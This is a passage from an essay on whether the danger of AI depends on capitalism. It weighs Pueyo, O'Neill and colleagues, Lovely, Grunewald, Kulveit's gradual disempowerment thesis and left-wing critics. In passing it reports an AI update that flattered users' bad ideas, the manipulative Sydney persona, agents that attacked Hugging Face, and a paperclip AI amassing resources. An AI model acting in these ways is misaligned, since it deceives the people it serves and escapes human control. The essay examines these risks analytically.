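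A Marxist can reply that a theory covering rats, tumours and coffee plantations hides who profits. Alexander asks what keeps a system going when everyone hates it, but the children who worked in the Staffordshire potteries had far more reason to hate the system than the owners did. The two-laboratory game has the same flaw, because it gives payoffs only to the laboratories. On this view, calling the problem a failure of coordination wrongly implies that everyone wants the same thing and only lacks a way to agree on it.

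That is a fair criticism of the claim that everyone loses, but the mechanism is still real. The owners could be richer than their workers and still be unable to shorten the working day alone. The Marxist question is most useful for predicting who will resist a way out. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown that September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed publicly by the same evening. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and sells chips to competing AI companies, had taken the opposite position two days earlier.

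## Whether the danger depends on the economic system

The root-cause claim blames the economic system for most of the danger from AI. An economic system could affect the danger in at least five ways, and not necessarily in the same direction:

- how fast people build more capable AI
- how much they spend on making it safe
- what kind of AI they build, such as a tool that answers questions or an agent that acts by itself
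- who bears the harm when something goes wrong
- how easily anyone can correct a mistake

A secretive state laboratory, for example, might build AI slowly but spend little on safety and hide its accidents.

An economy can also be more or less capitalist. The philosophy paper *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* defends a weak anticapitalism, which would make an economy less capitalist. The root-cause claim likewise has a weak version, that AI would be less dangerous if private owners made fewer of the decisions about it, and a strong version, that there would be no great danger without capitalism.

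For some harms the weak version is hard to deny. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues that AI could gradually erode liberal democracy by concentrating capital further, even without misuse or malfunction. He expects this damage even if AI makes most people better off in the near term. This kind of harm plainly depends on who owns the AI, but it is less obvious that the risk of extinction does.

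### Superintelligent firms in a free market

In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, describes a thought experiment in which engineers have solved the technical side of alignment. Governments leave markets almost entirely alone, and superintelligent software gradually takes over the running of firms. Pueyo asks what would happen to people under these conditions.

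He starts from a view held by several schools of economists, that firms tend to maximize their growth. Some managers want this, but Pueyo thinks it would happen anyway, by something like natural selection. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting the money they keep, which accountants call retained earnings. For all firms together, his equation amounts to this:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to investors − wear and tear − taxes

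Competition favours firms that cut their costs. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to zero if machines are cheaper, and taxes fall to whatever firms agree to pay.

Pueyo's most original prediction is that firms that pay profits to households will lose out to firms with no effective owners, or to firms owned by other firms. Suppose two firms of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half of this to its shareholders and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%. After 50 years the second firm is about ten times as large as the first. Pueyo expects that firms will eventually produce mainly for each other's investment, that the whole economy will grow for nobody's benefit, and that capitalists and senior managers will be displaced along with everyone else. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because it gives the rich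 a selfish reason to want a different economy.

Pueyo's thought experiment usefully shows that AI could be fully aligned with each firm's requirements and still leave people with nothing. But he concludes that nothing limits firms largely because he assumes away nearly all political limits on them. Real shareholders can often replace managers who never pay them, and a small firm can survive beside a huge one if it covers its costs.

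Pueyo also doubts that governments could remove the danger through regulation. As evidence he quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that he knew of no large movement to regulate AI because nobody knew how to write the rules. The European Union passed an AI law in 2024, so writing rules was less of an obstacle than it seemed, though that law has not been tested against a superintelligence.

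### Growth as a goal

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case that the danger of AI depends on the economic system. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for well-being within environmental limits. They argue that an economy at odds with human well-being is unlikely to produce AI that promotes well-being, and they call this the economic alignment problem.

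They write that developing human-level AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This is a very strong claim, because a model doesn't acquire that goal just by being developed in such an economy. Langosco's CoinRun agents learned to run to the right because the coin had been there during training. The economy influences a model less directly, through the tasks that developers choose and the time they allow for testing. The claim is most plausible for an AI that a company trains to run a business and scores on revenue, which is close to Pueyo's case.

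O'Neill and colleagues are more convincing when they say that competition, profit and speed pull developers away from safety. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that rich people will use AI to replace workers, and his comment that this is "not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Hinton was talking about unemployment and inequality, so the remark supports the claim about who bears the harm. He gives quite different reasons for fearing that people could lose control of AI.

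### Enough instead of more

Post-growth economists want AI to satisfice, or aim for enough of something rather than as much as possible. O'Neill and colleagues want it to meet several thresholds at once without maximizing any one thing. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner ring marks what people need, such as health and education, and whose outer ring marks what the environment can bear. An AI told to get everyone into the space between the rings would have a reason to stop, unlike one told to maximize GDP. O'Neill and colleagues say this makes a paperclip disaster harder to imagine.

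It probably does, but thresholds are proxy objectives too. The Soviet nail factory only had to meet its quota, and the Newark transplant programme only had to keep enough patients alive for a year. Using a dozen thresholds makes cheating harder, because a trick that improves one number may worsen another. The deeper problem is that a machine with a modest goal may keep acting to make sure it has met that goal. Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to make exactly a million paperclips and keeps acquiring resources so that it can check its count repeatedly. Changing the economic system doesn't solve that problem, and engineers who did solve it could use the solution in a profit-making company.

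O'Neill and colleagues also propose caps on the energy or computing power that AI uses. Their main reason is the rebound effect, in which people use a technology more because it has become more efficient. If new chips halve the electricity needed for each answer, and the lower price leads people to ask three times as many questions, total electricity use rises by half. A cap prevents this increase however many questions people want to ask. It could also slow the development of more capable AI in any economic system, by limiting the largest training runs.

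However, a fixed cap on computing would become less restrictive over time. According to figures O'Neill and colleagues collected, the smallest model able to score over 60% on a broad test of knowledge halved in size about every 3.3 months between 2022 and 2024. If the computing needed for training fell at the same rate, a laboratory could match last year's model with about a twelfth of last year's computing. The trend comes from only five models, but it suggests that a government would have to keep lowering the cap to limit progress.

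They also propose favouring tools over agents. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished tools that people control from tools that make people dependent. A program that predicts protein shapes for a biologist is a tool in this sense, while an agent that chooses experiments and orders the chemicals takes over part of her job. They cite a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

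The economic system may well affect this choice. Employers would like to stop paying wages, so agents that replace staff are worth more to them than tools that help staff. A society that guaranteed everyone a job, as O'Neill and colleagues recommend, would have less reason to build such agents. But an army would still want drones that keep working after they lose contact with their operators, and a government short of nurses might want agents as much as any company does.

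### How much of the case is evidence

O'Neill and colleagues present three sets of their own data. They estimate how quickly measures of AI are growing and find, for example, that the computing used to train the leading models doubled about every five months between 2010 and 2024. They convert five published forecasts, ranging from modest growth to human extinction, into paths for global GDP. They also compare job satisfaction with exposure to automation across 417 occupations. The most exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones in estimates from 2013, but this pattern weakened or even reversed in estimates from 2023, because language models can do some of the work of teachers and therapists.

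All of this concerns how fast AI is changing and whom it might hurt, but it doesn't compare the danger from AI in different economic systems. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the risks would be much lower in a post-growth economy because its goal would be sufficiency, it would share the benefits of AI, and companies would race each other less. These are features of the economy they hope for. The dispute is over whether a real country could have them all and still feel safe beside a neighbour that was building AI as fast as possible.

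O'Neill and colleagues would also turn the main AI companies into non-profits with collective ownership, or place AI under national or international control. They should be cautious about the first idea, because Pueyo notes that the ownerless firms in his nightmare scenario would technically be non-profits. OpenAI's history is another reason for caution. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a profit-making arm in 2019, when it needed far more money for computing than donors had provided. O'Neill and colleagues could fairly answer that a lone non-profit in a capitalist economy was bound to come under that pressure, but then converting one company at a time won't work.

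Their hopes are also somewhat circular. An old objection to planned economies, which Weber shared, is that planners can't do the necessary calculations without market prices. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that human-level AI might do these calculations, so that societies could distribute goods according to need. The new economy that is supposed to make AI safe would then depend on AI that is already safe enough to help run it.

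### Anthrax, reactors and Chinese provinces

Garrison Lovely's 2024 Jacobin article summed up the struggle over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". In an online discussion of the article, Erich Grunewald agreed that capitalist competition speeds up AI and makes safety harder, but doubted that another system would do much better. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalists. It also spent heavily on research, and in 1980, the only year for which Grunewald gives a comparison, that spending was a larger share of GDP than in the United States, Japan or Germany. He cites the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl as evidence that the Soviet Union was no more careful than its rivals.

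Both cases support him. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had ratified a treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier. Its government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators running a safety test broke rules and disabled protective systems on a reactor whose power could, under some conditions, rise briefly when the control rods were inserted to shut it down. Engineers had seen this dangerous flaw at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the authorities had neither corrected it nor made sure that the operators understood it.

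These cases count heavily against the strong root-cause claim, since a country without private capital took enormous technological risks and concealed the results. A defender of the claim could reply that capitalist rivals forced the Soviet Union to compete, but communist states also threatened each other. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

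A post-growth economist could make the better reply that the Soviet Union is a poor test of what O'Neill and colleagues propose. They want less growth and more democracy, while Soviet planners were as devoted to growth as any Western finance minister and answered to no voters or free newspapers. That is true, but no country has tried the economy they describe, so we don't know how safe it would be. The anthrax, moreover, came from a weapons programme, which a country can want whether or not it pursues growth.

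Grunewald's other example is China, where the state sets priorities for AI and directs or provides part of the investment. He thinks the state is motivated by security, control, strategic competition and growth much more than by free-market competition. According to Rapley (2025), part of this happens through provincial governments, which compete to meet national growth targets and steer resources to local AI firms. As a result, many developers grow at the same time, whereas in America capital flows to a few giant companies.

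China shows that a government can want a race as much as investors do, but not what would happen without capitalism, because its AI developers include private companies competing for profit. Rapley's account even gives O'Neill and colleagues some support, since the provinces back AI firms partly to meet growth targets. Lovely mentioned reports that the Chinese leadership cares less about human-level AI than about narrower uses such as facial recognition, though he had not yet looked into the reports closely. If the reports are right, a state's priorities can change what kind of AI people build without making it benign.

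### Who pays for a catastrophe

In his reply, Lovely said he had described the world as it is, without predicting how a completely different system would behave. He added that the philosopher David Chalmers had also told him socialist societies would face strong pressure to build human-level AI. But he thought it mattered that the leading laboratories were all corporations. A firm can raise its profits dramatically by automating work, while a government has to balance growth and military strength against stability, popular support and its reputation abroad, several of which mass unemployment would threaten.

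Lovely also described existential risk as an externality. A firm's owners can lose only what they have invested, and everyone else bears the rest of the damage. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American parent company, Union Carbide, eventually settled for $470 million. A government is responsible for more of the people who would be harmed, so Lovely thinks it is more likely than a firm to pay for prevention.

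In a hypothetical example, safety work costing $1 billion would reduce the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, it would prevent $10 billion in losses (1% of $1,000 billion), so it is well worth doing for the world as a whole. Whether anyone does it depends on how much of the loss would fall on whoever decides. Figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

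| Who decides | Loss it would bear | Expected gain from safety work | Cost to it | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| A state without a rival | 300 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A state in a race | 300 | 3 | 5 | No |
| All states acting together | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | Yes |

The firm skips the work because it would spend $1 billion to gain only $500 million. The state pays for the work because it would gain $3 billion from the same spending. But if the delay would let a rival get ahead and cost the state another $4 billion, the total cost would rise to $5 billion and the state would skip the work too.

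Lovely and Grunewald can therefore both be partly right. With the same technology and the same engineers, the firm would do no safety work and a state would do some, so Lovely is right that ownership can matter this much. But rivalry between states undoes the improvement, as Grunewald would expect. The firm would do the work, without capitalism being abolished, if a law made it liable for at least $100 billion of the damage, with insurance to cover what it couldn't pay. For the state in a race, an agreement with its rival would remove the extra $4 billion.

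The table is too favorable to governments because it assumes that a state's leaders care about everything their country would lose. The men who ruled the Soviet Union in 1979 did not live in Sverdlovsk, faced no election and kept the cause of the deaths there secret for the rest of their time in power. If leaders care about only a tenth of the national loss, their expected gain from the work is $0.3 billion, and they skip it even without a rival. The case for public control therefore depends on the public being able to punish the people in charge.

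It may also be a little unfair to firms. Pueyo points out to the rich that in a catastrophe that killed everyone, they would lose their lives as well as their shares. That gives owners a strong reason to take care if they believe in the danger, but it doesn't make them take into account the billions of other people who would die.

### Private computers and public bombs

Another participant argued that capitalism is likely to build AI faster than central planning. Progress depends largely on accumulating computers, and in a capitalist economy whoever owns the computers keeps the income from them. Microsoft, Meta and Google buy huge numbers of chips because they expect to profit. A central planner could decide to spend 20% of GDP on computers, but its officials would gain little more from this than other citizens, so they would have less reason to do it. The commenter mostly saw this as a point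 in capitalism's favour, but noted that people who think rapid progress is bad could use it to argue for restraining capitalism.

The other side replied that capitalism probably speeds up AI development, but not by enough to make the economic system the main way of thinking about existential risk. Neither side offered a measurement of this effect. O'Neill and colleagues found that private investment in generative AI doubled about every 11 months between 2019 and 2024, which shows how quickly investors can move when they expect a profit. States can also move quickly when they are afraid. The American government built the atomic bomb in about three years because it feared that Germany would get one first, and no official stood to get rich from it.

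Profit probably matters most in peacetime, when it gives people a reason to build more capable AI every year without anyone having to persuade a parliament that the country is in danger. A socialist world at peace might therefore reach superintelligence decades later than a capitalist one. The delay would be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control superintelligence, but much less so if the state also stopped funding their work.

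### Flattery and the Swiss model

Sanders and Schneier think people should make choices about technology and about the economy separately. They give AI's energy use as an example. Making models use less energy is a technical problem, but the technology doesn't require companies to keep training new models on the largest possible scale, or to run one on every web search. Companies do so because of market incentives.

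Two of Sanders and Schneier's examples come from outside the United States. Chinese developers give away models that are smaller, cheaper and more efficient than the leading American ones, and some can run on a personal computer. Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres together produced a model called Apertus. According to Sanders and Schneier, its developers used only data licensed for AI, trained it on existing public computers and powered it with hydroelectricity. They aimed to produce a public good and had no investors to repay.

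Apertus proves that a public body can build a language model without copying the habits of Silicon Valley. It doesn't show how such a body would behave under pressure, because Switzerland wasn't trying to beat anyone to superintelligence. A public project that had to match OpenAI's best model would need much more computing power and might start cutting corners. Sanders and Schneier attribute China's lean models to its different political and economic system, but they also mention that the United States restricts China's access to the best chips. American companies might also have built leaner models if they had been short of chips.

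Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the hardest of their examples to classify. They list it as a technological problem, and it is partly one. If people prefer being told that they are right, a model trained on their ratings of its answers learns to agree with them. This would also happen in a public laboratory that used the same ratings.

But a company also has to decide how to respond to a technical fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that praised even users' bad ideas. The company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Here the commercial motive made the fault worse. After the public complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the wish to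 keep customers happy also helped to correct the fault.

Sycophancy therefore belongs in both categories. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by training one model twice, once on ratings from ordinary users and once on ratings from people paid to check whether the advice was good. The flattery would be due to the training method if public and commercial developers got equally flattering models from the same ratings, and to the market if commercial developers more often chose to release the flattering version.

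Sanders and Schneier conclude that the aim should be to steer AI towards the public benefit, not to slow it down. They think people who propose a pause mistake a social problem for a technical one, and that China's success with open models shows any pledge to hold back would be futile. Their conclusion depends on which technical problems they have in mind. Their essay discusses factual errors, gullibility, flattery and false confidence, which are all tolerable while engineers work on them. But it appeared in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and slowing down could be a sensible technical response to a fault like that, whoever owns the laboratory. China's success shows that one country's restraint might achieve little, but not that an agreement including China would be futile.

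### Who can correct a mistake

Capitalism makes some mistakes hard to correct because people profit from them, as Meta did from its feed. But the states that sued Meta didn't own it and lost nothing by exposing it. A government that owns an AI laboratory can stop a project with a single order, more easily than any regulator can stop one at a private company, but it has to admit its own failure to do so.

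Chinese-style open models spread the benefits of AI and reduce the power of a few large firms, which pleases most critics of capitalism, but they also make errors harder to undo. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither a company nor a ministry can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

The history of nuclear power suggests that public ownership works better with an independent inspector. When a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979, its containment building kept most of the radiation in. Chernobyl's reactor had no full containment building. Private companies owned the American plant, but they had to satisfy a public regulator. Until the mid-1970s the US regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, also promoted nuclear power, and critics complained that this was weakening its safety oversight. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission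 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

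## How AI could make firms and states need people less

Regulators and public owners protect people only while governments have some reason to care what the public wants. Governments have mostly had such a reason, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. If AI could do the work and the policing, governments would need people less, and so would firms. Some writers conclude that critics of capitalism and people who fear AI are describing the same process, in which competition gives firms and states a motive to replace people with AI.

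### The argument step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say economies, cultures and states are already fairly well aligned with people, in the sense that these systems broadly reward whoever gives people what they want, not that they are just. People sometimes enforce this deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that all these systems need human labour and thought to run, so each has to keep enough people fed, educated and willing to take part.

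A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If machines did all these jobs better and more cheaply, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that insisted on human staff, or on human approval for every decision, would lose business to firms that didn't. The change could speed itself up, because students have less reason to train for a job that software may soon do.

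This could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with people working in teams with AI assistants. If those people let the assistant's judgment replace their own, their work may reflect human values less well but still outcompete other workers' output because it is faster.

Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs and customs spread only from person to person. An ideology that destroyed the communities holding it therefore tended to die out with them. AI systems can now also write, recommend and read, which could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small, harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes responded as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of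 later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make another company's model respond as Sydney.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that could include their relatives. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce that dependence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread through the same connections that people usually expect to let these systems correct one another, as when a government regulates a market. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and so weaken the rules that would have restrained them. Remedies can also backfire. If the state pays a basic income to everyone who has lost a job, people won't starve, but they will depend for their living on a state that depends less on them.

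In the mildest result, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but decide less and less. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving many unable to afford necessities. Pueyo's thought experiment about firms that produce only for each other has a similar outcome. No AI has to rebel or seize power in either account. Each system can do exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

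### From wages to votes

In an imaginary country, workers earn 55% of the income, owners of capital earn the rest, and the state taxes both at 20%. AI then doubles the country's income while wages fall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 55 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 45 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 11 | 8 |
| Tax from capital | 9 | 32 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 55% | 20% |

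Workers are poorer and the state has twice as much money. Workers have also lost more power than the tax figures show. Before the change, a general strike would also have stopped most of the businesses that earn the owners' income, so the state could have lost nearly all its revenue. After the change, the machines keep running during a strike, so the state loses at most 8 of its 40 in revenue.

So far, only the fall in labour's share of income has been observed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. It had been 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) quotes an economist who blames automation, while GDN Online notes that the share has been falling for decades and lists weaker trade unions and globalization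 among the reasons. AI can't have started a decline that began before the technology existed, though it could continue that decline. Kulveit and colleagues, using different figures, describe labour's share as stable at around 60% for over a century, so on their data this part of the process had barely begun.

The idea that taxes will come mainly from AI companies is a forecast. Butterick notes that in 2023 the American government got 48% of its revenue from income taxes and another 36% from payroll taxes. Some of that income tax falls on dividends and other investment income, but the government still relies heavily on people having jobs.

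The claim that such a state would stop answering to its citizens is also a forecast, and the evidence for it comes from oil-rich countries. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets its money from sources such as oil instead of from taxing what its people earn. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

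The record of oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Butterick more accurately says that the Gulf monarchies pay for their citizens' housing, health care and education but give them no say in who rules. These monarchies were never democracies, though, so oil didn't take democracy away from them. Venezuela is a better example of decline, since it was a stable democracy from 1958 until the 1990s, and Hugo Chávez then used oil money to build up his own power. Norway found oil in the 1960s, put the surplus into a fund now worth over $2 trillion, and is still a democracy. Oil revenue seems to make rule without consent easier, but not inevitable.

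The comparison with oil may also understate the problem. A Gulf monarch can do without his subjects' taxes but still needs people to guard the palace, and AI might replace those guards too.

### A system that still needs people

Chiang says the runaway machine already exists and is the corporation. Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that corporations and states are imperfectly aligned, and that AI could remove much of what aligns them even that far. A start-up differs from the strawberry-picking AI partly because it needs living customers and staff, and AI could end that difference. Meta and Purdue would then be examples of how institutions behave while they still depend on people.

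*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, reached a similar conclusion from the economics of Adam Smith. Smith wrote that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The essay calls a capitalist society a kind of collective superintelligence that serves each person's selfish interests in proportion to the capital they own. Such a society produces general prosperity because making other people well off has been the best way to get rich. Machines have multiplied what a worker can do, but they could produce nothing without workers, so owners have always needed them. An AI that could do any job would end that need. If 10,000 people owned all such machines, they could trade with one another and ignore everyone else. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the strikers' labour.

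Butterick instead starts from politics, borrowing the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies favour a particular distribution of power, whatever their inventors intended. Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The harvester had this effect because it worked well, and Butterick expects AI to do the same to the whole economy. He thinks AI companies will keep the public content with "goodies", meaning free or cheap goods and services. The constitution protects an American's speech, so she can insult the government and still get her unemployment benefit, but a company that provided her food and health care could cut her off for insulting it.

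In Butterick's essay the companies look after the public, but in *The benevolence of the butcher* the owners have no reason to. Both could be right about different periods. While citizens can still elect a government that might break up or heavily tax AI companies, those companies have a reason to be popular. If elections ceased to matter, any benefits to the public would depend on the owners' generosity. *The benevolence of the butcher* makes this objection to Sam Altman's proposal to pay everyone an income from a tax on capital, which it describes as still relying on the butcher's benevolence.

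### Owners, voters and cheap models

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that somebody would still own the machines. If AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest it for them, and if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it. Davidson accepts that most people could lose nearly all their economic power, but to a small group of other people. He guesses that, if engineers solve alignment, everyone losing power is still only about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

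The best objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control comes from Davidson, who asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. Defenders of the gradual scenario answer that ownership on paper is different from control. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings saw the threat to their power, and Charles I was executed and James II deposed before the crown lost it. So the example also suggests that powerful people fight when they see their power going.

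The argument from tax revenue understates the power of votes. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them and governments keep paying their pensions because they vote. Their votes count because a government that cancelled an election would need soldiers, judges and officials to go along with it. Automating the police and army therefore looks more dangerous than automating offices. A country where people still staffed the police but machines did all other paid work could probably keep its elections for a long time.

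Cheap AI might also spread ownership. If anyone can run a capable model on a home computer, no company can charge much for one. Butterick himself thinks that firms which replace their staff with AI may regret it, because their rivals can buy the same AI and produce the same work. But even if models were free, the owners of land, minerals, electricity and factories could still charge as much as buyers would pay. *The benevolence of the butcher* considers a more direct way of sharing control, in which every citizen holds part of a cryptographic key that AI systems need before they will obey an order. According to the essay, it isn't clear how to do this without letting a single stubborn citizen freeze the country.

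One step also doesn't have to lead to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without permanently losing power, which would require losing both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. If the argument needed four further steps, each with an independent 70% chance of happening, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the steps aren't independent, because each makes the next more likely. That is a reasonable answer, but they don't estimate how much more likely.

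Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. He also thinks that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of her life in any sense she would regret, though that would change if she could never again refuse treatment.

### Whether people would put up with it

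Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition, where all feedback makes things worse, but that real societies also push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the machine-breakers were.

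He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate more tightly than either. Jedlička expects fear of what is coming to matter as much as the technology. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reactions to an expected superintelligence become strong enough to change how AI develops, perhaps before one exists.

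Kulveit and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but their paper already covers some of this. They discuss protest and revolution, and fear that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. They also warn that countries that hold back on AI may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička is right that they say little about the years before the police are automated, when protest could still succeed. A revolt in those years might lead to laws that keep people in charge, or it might frighten the government into automating its police sooner.

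Jedlička concedes that a government that crushed a revolt could fix the existing order in place for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He doesn't claim that his framework can predict which of these will happen. His criticism is a good reason to distrust anyone who describes a single path, but it doesn't show that the path is unlikely.

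### An old worry about inequality?

Critics of capitalism have said much of this for two centuries, arguing that machines enrich their owners, that workers lose out and that wealth buys political influence. If Davidson is right that power would end up with a few people, gradual disempowerment could look like a restatement of their criticism.

Past movements against inequality, such as those that won the weekend and the wider vote, succeeded largely because workers could withhold their labour. If AI makes that labour unnecessary, inequality could become permanent, and people who put off dealing with it might lose the chance. This is a stronger reason for urgency than inequality alone, but it rests mostly on forecasts.

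It also gives each side a reason to take up the other's problem. Aligning AI with its owners doesn't help people who own none, and public ownership doesn't by itself make AI do what the public wants. The case is weaker for extinction, because the most speculative part of Kulveit and colleagues' paper is how lost influence would lead to everyone's death, including the owners'.

The two worries also lead to different recommendations. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to record how many major corporate decisions AI makes. A government that taxed AI heavily and divided the money equally would satisfy most people whose only concern was inequality. But if its police were machines that took orders from a single office, its citizens would have no way to defend their equal incomes.

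## How the left has responded to AI risk

The left is divided over how seriously to take AI, even though socialists have argued since the 19th century about machines that let employers do without workers. Some of the left's best-known writers on technology think that AI can't do most of what its makers promise and that the danger lies in the companies selling it. Others see their distrust of capital as a reason to take both the companies' ambitions and the risk of extinction seriously. A smaller group asks what socialists would want from AI.

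### A product that doesn't work

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Dan Kagan-Kans quotes the line in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 article in Transformer that attacks this way of thinking. The line builds on Bender's older argument that no amount of training on text can teach a language model what the text means, because the model learns only which words tend to go together, while meaning depends on how words relate to things in the world. A 2021 paper by Bender and three colleagues gave the idea its popular name by comparing language models to "stochastic parrots".

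Bender and Hanna expect AI to make people's jobs much worse, but not to take them. The left-wing magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI progress would stall and the investment bubble would burst.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, who also thinks of AI as a kind of autocomplete, explains how a weak product could attract so much money. Technology companies have to keep convincing investors that they will grow, so executives always need something new to promise.

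Doctorow's best argument is about work, and it doesn't depend on how good the product is. In Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he says that what a machine does matters much less than who it does it for and who it does it to. A translator who asks AI for a first draft when she finds one useful is a "centaur", his term for a person assisted by a machine. If her agency makes her correct 60 machine-translated pages a day at half the old rate, she becomes a "reverse centaur", because she is now assisting the machine. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, quotes Doctorow's suggestion that people disagree so sharply about AI tools because the enthusiasts chose to use them, while the people who call them worse than useless were forced to by their employers.

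### What the record leaves standing

Bender's argument is about what training on text can achieve in principle, so no improvement in AI could refute it. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict what AI will be able to do. Machines can replace workers without understanding the work, as calculators did with many clerks.

Predictions that AI would stall or fail have done badly, and it is a mistake to keep planning on them. Kagan-Kans points out that n+1 forecast a stall only weeks before companies released three much more useful models. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a software engineer who has come to dread his colleagues asking, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When he gives Claude a problem that has stumped the team, it produces an impressive solution within minutes. The word "autocomplete" also doesn't describe what the agents did when they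 attacked Hugging Face in July, whatever they understood.

But the engineer minded that his colleagues no longer treated him as an authority and that he now felt replaceable, not that Claude had solved the problem. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast with Jon Bateman, he describes an old power struggle in which bosses use new technology to weaken workers' position; better models give bosses more technology to use in this way.

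The data on jobs are harder to interpret. According to Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists found in payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by 16% in just over a year. Perhaps AI now does the work firms used to give beginners. Doctorow would say that employers believed the AI salesmen and replaced productive people with machines that can't do the job. If he is right, those firms' work should get worse and they should start hiring again. Either way, Bender and Hanna's assurance that AI won't replace your job does little for graduates who can't get hired.

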